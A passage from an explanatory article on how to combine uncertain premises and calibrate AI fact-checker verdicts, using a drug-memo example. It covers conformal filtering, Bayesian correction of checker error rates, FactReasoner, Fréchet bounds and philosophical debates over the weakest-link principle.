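| One claim, sources that deserve different weights | Weighted fusion | 0.90 |
| Different claims, all needed | Multiplication | 0.81 |
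| Different claims, any one enough | Co-multiplication | 0.99 |

Averaging does have a legitimate use here: it combines sources on the same claim that share their evidence. (Weighted fusion gives the same result only because the two assessments are identical.)

Each link between a premise and a conclusion also gets its own assessment. In their worked example, Herd and colleagues give every link a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. Even with complete belief in all the evidence, belief in the top-level claim is only 0.86, and the remaining 0.14 is uncertainty from the links. With more realistic evidence, belief drops to 0.74, with 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty. The inputs are illustrative, so the example shows how doubt passes through an argument but not whether the final numbers are accurate. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that cumulative fusion and the logical operators assume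 that the assessments share no evidence, which is often false in practice.

### Keeping a claim only with its supports

Testing each premise's necessity by hand is slow for a long text. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, have a language model record the structure as a graph. Each claim is a point, with an arrow to each claim that relies on it. A claim's ancestors are all the claims with a path of arrows leading to it. A reader can find the premises behind a conclusion by following the arrows backwards.

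They call an answer coherently factual if each claim in it can be deduced from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026), a follow-up, illustrates this with the proof that √2 is irrational, where the step "*p*² is even" counts only if the answer also keeps the earlier step "*p*² = 2*q*²".

An older method, by Mohri and Hashimoto, removes doubtful claims one by one, which can leave the remaining claims without support. In GPT-4's solution to a compound interest problem, for instance, it deleted the formula but kept the definitions of its variables.

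Rubin-Toles and colleagues filter an answer in three steps:

1. GPT-4 splits the answer into claims, and GPT-4o draws the graph.
2. GPT-4 writes five alternative answers to the same question. A claim that appears in few of them gets a high risk score.
3. A program removes every claim above a risk threshold, then every claim that has lost an ancestor.

To set the threshold they use conformal prediction, a statistical method that chooses a cut-off from examples people have already marked. If α is the error rate that the user will accept and *n* is the number of marked examples, then:

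1 − α ≤ P(the filtered answer is coherently factual) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1)

With 50 marked examples and an α of 0.1, the probability is between 0.90 and about 0.92. The lower bound requires new questions to come from the same mix as the marked ones, but it does not depend on graph quality. The upper bound also requires good graphs and an error in every unfiltered answer.

The main tests used MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The filter reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims, and 85% coherent factuality while keeping nearly 90% of them. The older method missed its targets by this stricter standard. The model made errors on 28% of the problems without help. When it completed solutions filtered with an α of 0.05, the error rate fell to 10% with the graph method but only to 26% with the older one. On FELM, a set of reasoning problems in words,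 the graph method came close to its targets but sometimes missed them.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues compared ten of GPT-4o's graphs with hand-drawn ones. GPT-4o's graphs differed from these by an average of 1.8 edits, and all ten met the requirements for the upper bound. Graphs from the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct differed by an average of 10.7 edits, and only four of ten met the requirements. GPT-4o struggled with longer solutions, so machine-drawn graphs need checking. For biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and contained loops, since most facts about a person's life don't follow from one another.

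The method is harder to apply to an argument like the drug memo. The guarantee covers the share of filtered answers, across many questions, that are coherently factual. It doesn't cover the probability that one particular conclusion is true, or whether the filter will keep that conclusion. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also assume monotonicity, which holds for mathematical proofs but not for the memo's argument.

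Their graphs also can't represent two reasons that are each enough on their own, because the filter treats every ancestor as required. A graph might have arrows to P2 from both the claim about the wholesaler and the claim about the state stockpile. If the filter removed the stockpile claim, it would also remove P2 and the memo's conclusion, even though the wholesaler could supply the whole county.

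## Turning verdicts into probabilities

The calculations so far treat the support scores of the memo's premises as probabilities, which is justified only if the scores are calibrated. Many checkers produce numbers between 0 and 1 that measure something else, and even small biases in the scores compound when an argument needs several premises.

### What support scores measure

Some scores measure how well a passage matches the claim. The checker in *Trust but Verify* (2026) calculates the similarity between the two texts, and *R2VC* (2026) uses overlapping text and matching numbers as one of its signals. But a passage can closely match a claim and still contradict it, as "the county cannot supply drug X" does with P2. Both systems therefore add an entailment model, which estimates how likely a passage is to support the claim, contradict it or do neither. *R2VC* also uses the highest support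 probability among all the passages as a signal. This number tends to rise as the search returns more passages, even for a false claim, because each passage gives the model another chance to make a mistake.

Other scores come from asking a language model how confident it is. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) compared this stated confidence with a score based on the share of an answer's checked claims that passed. It evaluated both by expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between scores and observed frequencies across groups of similar scores. On 958 items, the ECE was 0.139 for stated confidence and 0.093 for the score based on passed checks.

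Agreement can also serve as a score. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) describes sampling several responses from a model and measuring how far they agree. However, a model can repeat the same misconception every time. Counting sources has a similar problem if they copy one another. *GraphEcho* (2026) tests AI agents by presenting one piece of evidence for a claim and one against it, then adding four more versions of the supporting piece. These versions contain nothing new, so they should not change the verdict.

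A score can rank claims well and still be badly calibrated. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested ten scoring methods on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. One common method asks a model whether a statement is true and compares the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False". In English it had an AUROC of 0.744 but an ECE of 0.236. Their own method, which compares how likely a model is to produce the statement under a "factual" and a "non-factual" instruction, had an AUROC of 0.778 and an ECE of 0.158. In Hindi its ECE was only 0.060, but its AUROC was 0.581, so the well-calibrated scores barely separated true statements from false ones.

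### Correcting a verdict with Bayes' theorem

Suppose a checker passes 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. To work out what its verdict on a premise is worth, the auditor also needs a prior, the probability that the premise is true before the check. Bayes' theorem combines the two (the vertical bar means "given"):

P(true | passed) = P(passed | true) × P(true) ÷ [P(passed | true) × P(true) + P(passed | false) × P(false)]

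With a prior of 0.8, we expect 80 of 100 claims to be true. The checker passes 72 of the 80 true claims and 4 of the 20 false ones, so a claim it passes is true with probability 72 ÷ 76, or about 0.95. It rejects the other 8 true claims and 16 false ones, so a claim it rejects is still true with probability 8 ÷ 24, or about 0.33.

| Prior | After "supported" | After "not supported" |
|---|---|---|
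| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.03 |

The same verdict can therefore leave a premise almost certain or only slightly more likely to be true than false. But a given verdict always multiplies the odds, the probability of true divided by the probability of false, by the same factor. For this checker, "supported" multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5, and "not supported" multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or one eighth. A "supported" verdict from a second checker with the same error rates would multiply the odds by 4.5 again only if its mistakes were independent of the first one's.

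The auditor can estimate a prior from other texts by the same model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests:

share true = (pass rate − pass rate for false claims) ÷ (pass rate for true claims − pass rate for false claims)

If the checker passes 76% of the claims in a large batch of memos, the share of true claims is (0.76 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.80. The two error rates have to be estimated from claims that people have labelled, and small samples make the answer imprecise. In one case Lee and colleagues work through, a confidence interval narrower than 0.1 requires about 200 labelled examples, however many verdicts the checker provides.

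The batch should also resemble the premise. Claims about approval dates are easy to get right, so a prior based on them would be too high for P4, the claim that the trial's patients resemble the county's.

If a checker gives scores instead of labels, the auditor can use labelled claims to fit a curve that maps each score to how often claims with that score are true. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Platt scaling, one such method, reduced the ECE of the share of passed checks from 0.111 to 0.060 on held-out test items.

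### Error rates of current checkers

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Jev, a much cheaper commercial model that returns a label and a probability but no text, on 495 human-labelled claims. The two were statistically indistinguishable on the usual accuracy measure, but Jev passed 23% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14% for Astra. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) tested three small open models on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims. The table gives pass rates based on both papers' counts, and its last two columns apply Bayes' theorem with a prior of 0.8.

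| Checker | Test | Passes supported claims | Passes other claims | After a pass | After a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 495 claims | 73% | 14% | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Jev | 495 claims | 82% | 23% | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2,035 claims | 63% | 3% | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,035 claims | 74% | 8% | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Mistral 7B | 2,035 claims | 82% | 20% | 0.94 | 0.47 |

With this prior, a claim rejected by any of the five still has roughly even odds of being supported, because all five reject many supported claims. A failed check on a required premise is therefore a reason to recheck the evidence before giving up on the argument.

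These rates may not hold for other texts. Qwen3 and Astra checked different claims, so Qwen3's 3% doesn't show that it is the stricter checker. All the systems Zheng and colleagues tested passed a larger share of unsupported claims than any checker in the table. The human labels also contain mistakes. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous items from existing benchmarks before comparing checkers on them.

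"Supported" also differs from "true". Under the rule that Do Rosario and Atef follow, a true claim counts as unsupported if the document doesn't establish it, and a false claim counts as supported if the document repeats the error. The table therefore gives the probability that the source supports each claim. Suppose the auditor is 95% sure that the county report supports P2, thinks such reports are right 90% of the time, and would give P2 a probability of 0.5 if the report did not support it. The probability that P2 is true is then 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.88.

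### When the checker finds no evidence

The label "not enough evidence" may mean that the search found nothing or that it found only weak evidence. *Trust but Verify* also applies the label to any verdict with a confidence below 0.6. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues tried applying it whenever an entailment model and a language model disagreed, hoping to prevent mistakes. With Qwen3, the rule corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overturned 133 right ones, and accuracy fell from 81% to 75%. Even without the rule, about 22% of Qwen3's "not enough evidence" verdicts were on claims that the source supports.

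The label has no agreed number. *Trust Before Fusion* (Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov, 2026) counts an "uncertain" answer as 0.25 in its main score, but an "uncertain" claim as 0 in a separate check of individual facts. The choice matters a great deal for a required premise. Suppose the checker finds nothing about P2, the other three scores stand, and the premises are independent. The probability that all four are true is 0 if the auditor scores P2 as 0, 0.30 if they score it as 0.5, and 0.60 if they leave it out.

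Scoring an undecided premise 0 treats a gap in the evidence as proof that the premise is false. *FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) checked AI-written answers to 200 history questions against Wikipedia and then against Google results. In one configuration, the average number of undecided claims per answer fell from 10 with Wikipedia to 3 with Google, and factual precision rose from 0.45 to 0.76, though the answers were the same.

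Scoring a claim at 0.5 when the checker finds nothing about it ignores the prior and can break the rules of probability. If the county will buy the drug from exactly one of three wholesalers and the checker finds nothing about any of them, scoring each possibility at 0.5 gives a total of 1.5 instead of 1. The score also doesn't distinguish a lack of evidence from strong evidence on both sides. Leaving out a required premise is worse, because it has the same effect as assuming the premise is certain.

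It is better to estimate how often the search would find nothing if the premise were true and if it were false. Approval dates are easy to look up, so failing to find a claimed date is evidence against it. If the search finds nothing for 10% of true dates and 60% of false ones, a prior of 0.8 falls to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.12) = 0.40. For P3, which concerns what patients will do, the search may be equally likely to find nothing whether the premise is true or false, in which case the prior doesn't change.

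### Keeping ignorance separate

Subjective logic, a theory that Audun Jøsang developed, records how much evidence there is alongside what it favours. It is the source of the belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u* that Herd and colleagues use. An opinion about a claim consists of these three numbers and a base rate *a*, which *PaTAS* (2025) defines as the claim's prior probability in the absence of evidence. The projected probability, the single number that a reader can use in calculations, is:

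P = *b* + *a* × *u*

Adding half of the uncertainty to the belief, as in the earlier example of eight observations, amounts to a base rate of 0.5.

Suppose instead that *a* is 0.8 for two premises. The checker has found no evidence about the first, so *b* and *d* are 0, *u* is 1, and the projected probability is 0.80. It has found eight observations supporting the second and two against it. The counting rule that Herd and colleagues use then gives *b* = 0.67, *d* = 0.17 and *u* = 0.17, so the projected probability is also 0.80.

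If the checker later finds two observations against each premise, the first premise's probability drops from 0.80 to 0.40, while the second's drops only to 0.69. An auditor who had recorded only 0.80 for both would not know that one more search could overturn the first.

This method still depends on judgement, because the base rate is a prior and someone has to decide what counts as one observation. If the auditor treats every failed search as pure uncertainty, the opinion also fails to account for cases like the approval date, where finding nothing is itself evidence.

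### How FactReasoner scores claims

FactReasoner, the system that Marinescu and colleagues built, calculates a probability for each claim from all the retrieved evidence, including evidence that conflicts. It is also the basis of the checker that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use. It works in five steps:

1. A language model splits the text into claims, which the paper calls atoms.
2. A search retrieves passages, called contexts, for each atom: up to three from Wikipedia or five from Google.
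3. A model compares pairs of texts and estimates the probability that a context supports or contradicts an atom. One version also compares the contexts with each other.
4. The program builds a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of true and false atoms and contexts. To do so it multiplies the priors and the strengths of the links, then scales the results to add up to 1.
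5. For each atom, it adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in which the atom is true. The total is the atom's posterior, its probability after the evidence.

In this example, an atom has a prior of 0.5, and two contexts each have a prior of 0.99. The first context supports the atom with probability 0.8, and the second contradicts it with probability 0.9. The support link has a weight of 0.2 when the context is true and the atom is false, and 0.8 otherwise. The contradiction link has a weight of 0.1 when the context and atom are both true, and 0.9 otherwise. A false context has no bearing on the atom, so each link's weight is then the same whether the atom is true or false.

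Adding up the cases gives:

- Atom true: 0.5 × 0.8 × (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.0432
- Atom false: 0.5 × (0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8) × 0.9 = 0.0927

The posterior is 0.0432 ÷ (0.0432 + 0.0927) = 0.32. Marinescu and colleagues then add a third context that has no bearing on the atom but contradicts the second context. This weakens the case against the atom and raises its posterior to 0.59. The prior also affects the label. With only the first two contexts, a prior of 0.8 would give a posterior of 0.65, and the program would label the atom true instead of false.

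Marinescu and colleagues compared FactReasoner with three checkers that prompt a language model for each verdict. The test used 157 biographies written by ChatGPT and labelled by people. F1 combines the share of passed claims that are really supported with the share of supported claims that pass. The error is the average gap between a biography's estimated and true factual precision. These results are for Llama 3.1 70B:

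| Checker | F1, Wikipedia | Error, Wikipedia | F1, Google | Error, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| FactVerify | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| VeriScore | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| FactReasoner, each atom's own contexts | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| FactReasoner, all contexts | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.16 |

With Wikipedia, the full version clearly did best. The version that compared each atom only with its own contexts did no better than FActScore, so most of the gain seems to come from sharing evidence between atoms rather than from the probability model. With Google results, the full version's lead in F1 nearly disappeared and its error was the largest of the five. Marinescu and colleagues suspect that noisier web pages caused the model to predict support that wasn't there.

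Sharing evidence also takes much more computation. A biography with 31 atoms and three different contexts for each needs 2,883 comparisons, while a checker that judges each atom once needs 31 prompts. None of the accuracy measures tests calibration, so an auditor can't assume that atoms with a posterior of 0.9 are true 90% of the time.

FactReasoner outputs a probability for each atom, along with summary scores such as factual precision. It links contexts to atoms, and in one version contexts to each other, but it doesn't link atoms to each other. An auditor could enter the memo's conclusion as an eleventh atom. But if no retrieved passage directly supported or contradicted it, its probability would stay at 0.5 whether the four required premises came out at 0.99 or 0.01.

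## Combining premises that must all be true

The drug memo's conclusion requires four premises to be true, and they scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.70. If these scores are calibrated probabilities, the probability that all four premises are true is between 0.45 and 0.70. The earlier figure of 0.54 assumes that the premises are independent. The lower limit comes from a theorem that limits how uncertain a valid argument's conclusion can be, given the uncertainty of its premises.

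### The uncertainty-sum theorem

In this theorem, the uncertainty of a claim is the probability that it is false, so a premise at 0.95 has an uncertainty of 0.05. (Subjective logic uses the same word for missing evidence, which is a different quantity.) Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, state the result for valid arguments and credit the proof to earlier work by Adams and by Patrick Suppes:

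uncertainty of the conclusion ≤ sum of the premises' uncertainties

In a valid argument, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, so the conclusion's uncertainty can't exceed the probability that at least one premise is false. As with the bounds for an average score, that probability can't exceed the expected number of false premises, which is the sum of all the premises' uncertainties. This proof doesn't assume that the premises are independent.

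Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, uses an example to show how the theorem constrains a reasoner. A student, John, reads a notice that either Dullard or Bright will give this week's logic lecture. He then meets Bright hurrying away to an appointment, infers that Dullard is lecturing, and goes to the pub. If John is at least 99% sure of the notice and at least 99% sure that Bright isn't lecturing, he has to be at least 98% sure that Dullard is. If he finds that hard to accept, he has to either raise his confidence in the conclusion or lower his confidence in a premise, but the theorem doesn't determine which.

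Invalid arguments have no such limit. Suppose Mary is 90% likely to get a higher mark than John in a test, and John is 80% likely to get a higher mark than Sue. Mary must then be at least 70% likely to get a higher mark than Sue. But Edgington points out that if the same figures were for who will beat whom at tennis, we could consistently think Mary has no chance against Sue, because beating John doesn't guarantee beating someone he beats.

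As in the tennis case, the memo's premises could all be true without admissions falling. The theorem still applies to the claim that all four premises are true, because that claim does follow from P1 to P4. Its uncertainty is at most 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.55, so its probability is at least 0.45. Any doubt about the step from the premises to the conclusion adds to this uncertainty.

Adams and Levine also show that the limit can't be lowered without further information. If the premises are consistent and the conclusion needs all of them, some assignment of probabilities makes the conclusion's uncertainty equal to the sum of the premises' uncertainties, or to 1 if the sum is larger than 1.

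### Premises the conclusion can do without

The simple sum is too pessimistic when an argument has spare premises. Adams and Levine therefore give each premise a weight. A group of premises is essential if the conclusion no longer follows once the whole group is gone, and minimal if no smaller part of it is essential. A premise's weight, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls its degree of essentialness, is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal essential group it belongs to. A premise that belongs to no such group has a weight of 0. The refined result is:

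uncertainty of the conclusion ≤ sum of (weight × uncertainty) over all premises

For example, the conclusion "the trial found the effect and the county can supply the drug" might be drawn from four premises: the trial result (0.95), a wholesaler that could supply every patient (0.80), a state stockpile that could also do so (0.50), and the approval date (0.99). The trial result is essential on its own, so its weight is 1. The wholesaler and the stockpile are essential only as a pair, so each has a weight of ½. The approval date is not needed, so its weight is 0. The simple sum of the uncertainties is 0.76, but the weighted sum is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.40.

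In this case, the auditor can do better still by dropping the stockpile, because the conclusion follows from the trial result and the wholesaler alone. Their uncertainties add up to only 0.25, and a doubtful backup can't make the conclusion any less certain.

The weights are more useful when no single premise is essential. Suppose a conclusion is true exactly when at least two of three premises are true, and each premise has an uncertainty of 0.1. Adding the uncertainties of any two premises limits the conclusion's uncertainty to 0.2. The argument still works without any one premise but fails without any two, so each premise has a weight of ½ and the limit falls to 0.15. If the premises are independent, the conclusion's actual uncertainty is only 0.028.

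Adams and Levine apply this to a telephone survey in which 1,000 people each report being a Democrat, and each report has an uncertainty of 0.02. The reports together imply that all 1,000 are Democrats, but their uncertainties sum to 20, so the theorem puts no useful limit on that conclusion's uncertainty. The weaker conclusion that more than 900 are Democrats has an uncertainty of at most 0.2. In general, if *n* premises each have an uncertainty of ε, the conclusion that more than *a* of them are true has an uncertainty of at most ε ÷ (1 − *a*/*n*).

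Some valid arguments seem much stronger than these limits allow. Suppose 45 reports compare ten objects in pairs, and each states that its two objects are identical. If each report has an uncertainty of 0.1, the conclusion that all ten are identical could have an uncertainty of 0.5. But if the errors are independent and every way of sorting the objects into identical groups is equally likely beforehand, the uncertainty is at most 0.02, even with reports that are right only two times in three. Adams and Levine call such arguments "deceptively deductive" because most of people's confidence in them comes from an unstated assumption about how errors occur.

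### The range for required premises

All of the memo's required premises have a weight of 1, so there is no spare support to exploit. When nothing is known about how *n* premises with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ depend on one another, the probability that all of them are true lies within the Fréchet bounds, which take their name from the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

max(0, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ − (*n* − 1)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ min(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ)

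The lower bound is the uncertainty-sum theorem written in terms of probabilities. Edgington explains both bounds for two claims with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, laid lengthwise in the box. The overlap between the matches represents the probability that both claims are true. The matches have a total length of 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7, and they can't overlap by more than 0.8, the length of the shorter match.

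For the memo, the two bounds and the product for independent premises are:

- Lower bound: 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.70 − 3 = 0.45
- Product: 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.54
- Upper bound: 0.70

Among 100 memos whose required premises have these scores, we expect P1 to be false in 5, P2 in 10, P3 in 10 and P4 in 30. If no memo has more than one false premise, 55 memos contain an error and 45 have all four premises right. If all the errors fall in the same 30 memos, 70 have all four right. If the errors are independent, about 54 do. An auditor who knows how the premises depend on one another can say where in this range the memo lies. Even the top of the range, 0.70, is far below the average score of 0.94.

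The product can also cover a chain of inferences. *Probabilistic Strength of Arguments with Structure* (Prakken, 2018) measures an argument's strength by the probability that all its premises and conclusions are true together. In one example, someone sees smoke, infers that there is smoke, and then infers that there is a fire. Suppose the observation is right with probability 0.9, and there is a fire in 80% of cases with smoke. The strength is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, as long as the chance of fire depends only on whether there is smoke.

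Prakken notes that this kind of assumption often fails. Most people who live in Denmark speak Danish, but in his example most English-speaking university employees there do not. If someone is known to be such an employee, multiplying by the general figure gives too high an answer. The memo's auditor would make the same mistake by using the usual rate at which patients take their medicines when the county report describes patients who often miss doses.

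### How quickly small doubts add up

The table shows the product for independent premises that all have the same probability. Its last column gives the number of premises at which the lower bound reaches 0.

| Probability of each premise | 10 premises | 20 premises | 50 premises | Product falls to one half or less at | Lower bound reaches 0 at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 69 premises | 100 premises |
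| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 14 premises | 20 premises |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 7 premises | 10 premises |

The product of the premises' probabilities falls to one half when the number of premises is roughly 0.7 divided by each premise's probability of being false. Working backwards from a target joint probability is often more useful. For four independent premises to have a joint probability of 0.90, each needs a probability of about 0.974. For 20 premises, each needs about 0.995, and few checkers are accurate enough to tell 0.995 from 0.98.

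Small biases in the scores have a large effect on the joint probability. Twenty independent premises at 0.95 give 0.36, but if the checker is slightly overconfident and the right figure is 0.92, they give 0.19. An average error of only 0.03 per premise cuts the result almost in half. Errors in both directions have a much smaller effect. If ten of the premises really have a probability of 0.98 and the other ten 0.92, the product is 0.35, nearly the same as for 20 premises at 0.95. So an auditor should worry more about a checker whose scores are consistently too high or too low than about one whose scores vary a little in both directions.

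Bias matters even though the memo has only four required premises. If every score is 0.03 too high, correcting them lowers the product from 0.54 to 0.47, which makes it more likely than not that at least one premise is false. Edgington warns that exact degrees of belief are an idealisation and that conclusions should not depend on small numerical differences, so the official should read 0.54 as "about even".

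The way the checker splits the argument can introduce another bias. Suppose it splits P1 into three claims, about the patients, the measurements and the statistics, and gives each 0.95 out of habit. P1's contribution falls from 0.95 to 0.86 and the product for the whole memo falls to 0.49, though nobody has learned anything new about the trial. If P1 has a probability of 0.95, the probability that all three parts are true must also be 0.95, so at least some of them need higher scores. A long list of required premises may reflect a weak argument or just a checker that splits sentences finely.

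### The case for taking the minimum

Some philosophers reject multiplication altogether. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, defends the weakest-link principle, by which the conclusion of a deductive argument is as justified as its least justified premise. In non-deductive arguments, the strength of each inference also counts as a link. By this rule the memo scores 0.70, provided the step from its premises to its conclusion is at least that strong.

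Pollock's main argument against multiplying the premises' probabilities is that it would rule out ordinary reasoning. A hundred independent premises, each with probability 0.99, have a joint probability of 0.37. Yet an engineer building a bridge will readily use a hundred independent measurements to calculate the size of a girder. Pollock argues that if each measurement is justified, the result of a correct calculation must be justified too. He concludes that degrees of justification can't work like probabilities.

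He adds two more arguments in a later paper, *Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification*. First, probability theory gives every necessary truth a probability of 1. If justification worked the same way, people would have been fully justified in believing Fermat's last theorem before Andrew Wiles proved it. Second, a mind or program has to calculate its degrees of justification quickly, but multiplying makes sense only for independent claims. A reasoner shouldn't lose confidence by combining "P and Q" with "Q and P", since the two are equivalent. No general procedure can detect every such equivalence in first-order logic, and even in simpler logics the search can take very long, whereas taking the minimum requires no search.

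In *Arguments and Their Strength*, Verheij responds on behalf of the probabilists. He argues that the lowest premise probability is a correct upper limit on the probability that all the premises are true, and that Pollock treats this limit as the exact value to keep the calculation fast. Verheij also denies that separately supported conclusions can always be combined. If one witness implicates one suspect and a second witness implicates another, each accusation has some support, but the claim that both are true has none. On Fermat's theorem, he distinguishes what the ideal standard supports from what people could actually justify, which changed when Wiles found his proof.

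The bridge example gives only limited support to the weakest-link principle, because the engineer doesn't usually need all hundred measurements to be exactly right. Girders have safety margins, so the bridge may be safe if at least 95 of the measurements are good enough. The probability of that is over 0.999 if the errors are independent, and the survey formula gives at least 0.83 even if nothing is known about dependence. The engineer can therefore be confident without the principle. If one bad measurement could bring the bridge down, the 63% chance of at least one would be a strong reason to measure again.

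Pollock's point about computation is more serious, because a checker that has to test every pair of claims for dependence will be slow. But the Fréchet lower bound takes only a few additions and holds however the claims depend on each other, so speed alone doesn't justify reporting the minimum as the combined confidence.

The minimum also doesn't depend on how many premises an argument has. If the memo needed another 19 independent premises at 0.95, the minimum would still be 0.70, but the product would fall to 0.20. The minimum is more useful for deciding which premise to check next. Walton observes that an opponent in a debate is drawn to the weakest premise and can't rationally be persuaded that the conclusion is more plausible than that premise. P4 is the memo's weakest premise, and raising it from 0.70 to 0.80 would raise the product from 0.54 to 0.62, while making P1 certain would raise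 it only to 0.57.

### Lotteries and prefaces

Two well-known paradoxes show why accepting each claim in a list doesn't justify believing that they are all true. In the lottery paradox, exactly one of the million tickets in a fair lottery will win. For each ticket, it is reasonable to be almost certain that it will lose. But together these million claims imply that no ticket will win, which is false. In the preface paradox, an author believes each statement in her book, yet writes in the preface that the book is bound to contain a mistake. Both attitudes seem reasonable, although the book can't contain a mistake if every statement in it is true.

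The probabilities explain both cases. In the lottery, the million claims each have an uncertainty of one in a million, so their uncertainties add up to 1. Only one ticket can win, so no two claims can be false together, and the joint probability is at its lower bound of 0. Multiplying as though the claims were independent would give 0.37. The book is a milder case because it could be free of errors. If it has 300 independent statements, each with a 0.99 probability of being true, the probability that they are all true is about 0.05.

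Edgington uses the paradoxes to argue against the idea that a person simply believes a claim, disbelieves it or does neither. On that view, it seems harmless to go from believing each of two claims to believing both together, but someone who repeats this step often enough ends up believing that no ticket will win. If belief comes in degrees, each step lowers confidence slightly, so a million steps can reduce it to nothing.

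The weakest-link principle seems to have a problem here, because the minimum of the million probabilities is 0.999999. Pollock answers that the reasons cancel out before anyone can combine them. If tickets 2 to 1,000,000 all lose, ticket 1 must win, so the reasons for expecting the other tickets to lose together give a reason for expecting ticket 1 to win. By the weakest-link principle, this reason is as strong as the reason for expecting ticket 1 to lose, so the two cancel. The same is true of every ticket, so nobody is justified in believing that any particular ticket will lose.

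This avoids the absurd conclusion, but it means refusing to believe something with a probability of 0.999999. Lasonen-Aarnio (2009) argues in *Is There a Viable Account of Well-Founded Belief?* that views of this kind either imply that very few of our beliefs are justified or have to treat some lotteries differently from others for no good reason. A reader who works with probabilities can avoid the problem by assigning 0.999999 to the claim that any given ticket will lose and 0 to the claim that they will all lose.

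### Each premise or the whole case?

The philosopher William Lane Craig long taught that a valid argument is good if each premise is more probable than its denial. A reader pointed out that three independent premises, each with a probability of 0.75, meet this test even though the probability that all three are true is only 0.42. In *Deductive Arguments and Probability* (2016), Craig accepts that his test was inadequate and credits the philosopher Timothy McGrew with changing his mind.

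McGrew argues that to guarantee that everything that follows from the premises is more probable than not, the premises must be jointly more probable than not, because "all the premises are true" is itself one of their consequences. Craig adds that the conclusion of such an argument has a probability of at least 0.42, and possibly more, because it could be true even if a premise is false.

Courts face the same choice between testing each part and testing the whole. Philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) made the problem famous. In a civil case, the person suing usually has to prove each element of the claim on the balance of probabilities, which many people interpret as a probability above 0.5. Suppose a woman suing a driver must show that he was careless and that the crash, rather than an old condition, caused her back injury. If each element has a probability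 of 0.7, both meet the standard. But if they are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.49, so her whole claim is slightly more likely to be false than true.

One answer is to apply the threshold to the whole case, so that the result doesn't depend on how lawyers divide up a claim. With a separate test for each element, a claim with a probability of 0.49 fails as a single element but passes if someone splits it into two independent parts at 0.7. However, a whole-case threshold makes claims with many elements hard to prove. With five independent elements, each would need a probability of about 0.87.

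Another reply is that the problem is smaller in practice because the elements of a real case are rarely independent. If the same witness supports both elements, a jury that believes her about the driver will be more inclined to believe her about the injury. If the second element has a probability of 0.9 given the first, the joint probability is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the case passes whether the elements are judged separately or together. But this depends on the facts, and elements that tend to exclude each other would have a lower joint probability than independent ones.

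A third approach compares complete stories. In the example with independent elements, the claimant's story has a probability of 0.49. The story in which the driver was careful but the crash caused the injury has 0.21, as does the one in which the driver was careless but the injury was old. The story in which the claimant is wrong on both counts has 0.09. Hers is the most probable of the four, so she wins. The objection is that the driver has to pay despite a 51% chance that he isn't liable.

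Cohen concluded that legal proof uses a different kind of probability, in which a combined claim is as well supported as its least supported part. This is close to Pollock's weakest-link principle, and it lets the claimant win with 0.7. It also has a similar problem, since adding doubtful elements to a case doesn't weaken it unless one of them is less well supported than all the existing elements.

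The choice is easier for the county official than for a court, because she doesn't have to be fair to two parties and the memo's case depends on all four premises being true. Each premise passes a threshold of 0.5 on its own. The probability that all four are true passes it by a small margin if the premises are independent, but could fall below it if they are not.

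## Allowing for dependence between premises

The drug memo's figure of 0.54 assumes that its four required premises are independent. But the checker judged both P2 (the county can supply the drug) and P3 (patients will take it as prescribed) against the same county health report. Allowing for this raises the figure to about 0.57. Other kinds of dependence would lower it, and dependence has the opposite effect on convergent reasons.

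### Dependent facts and dependent errors

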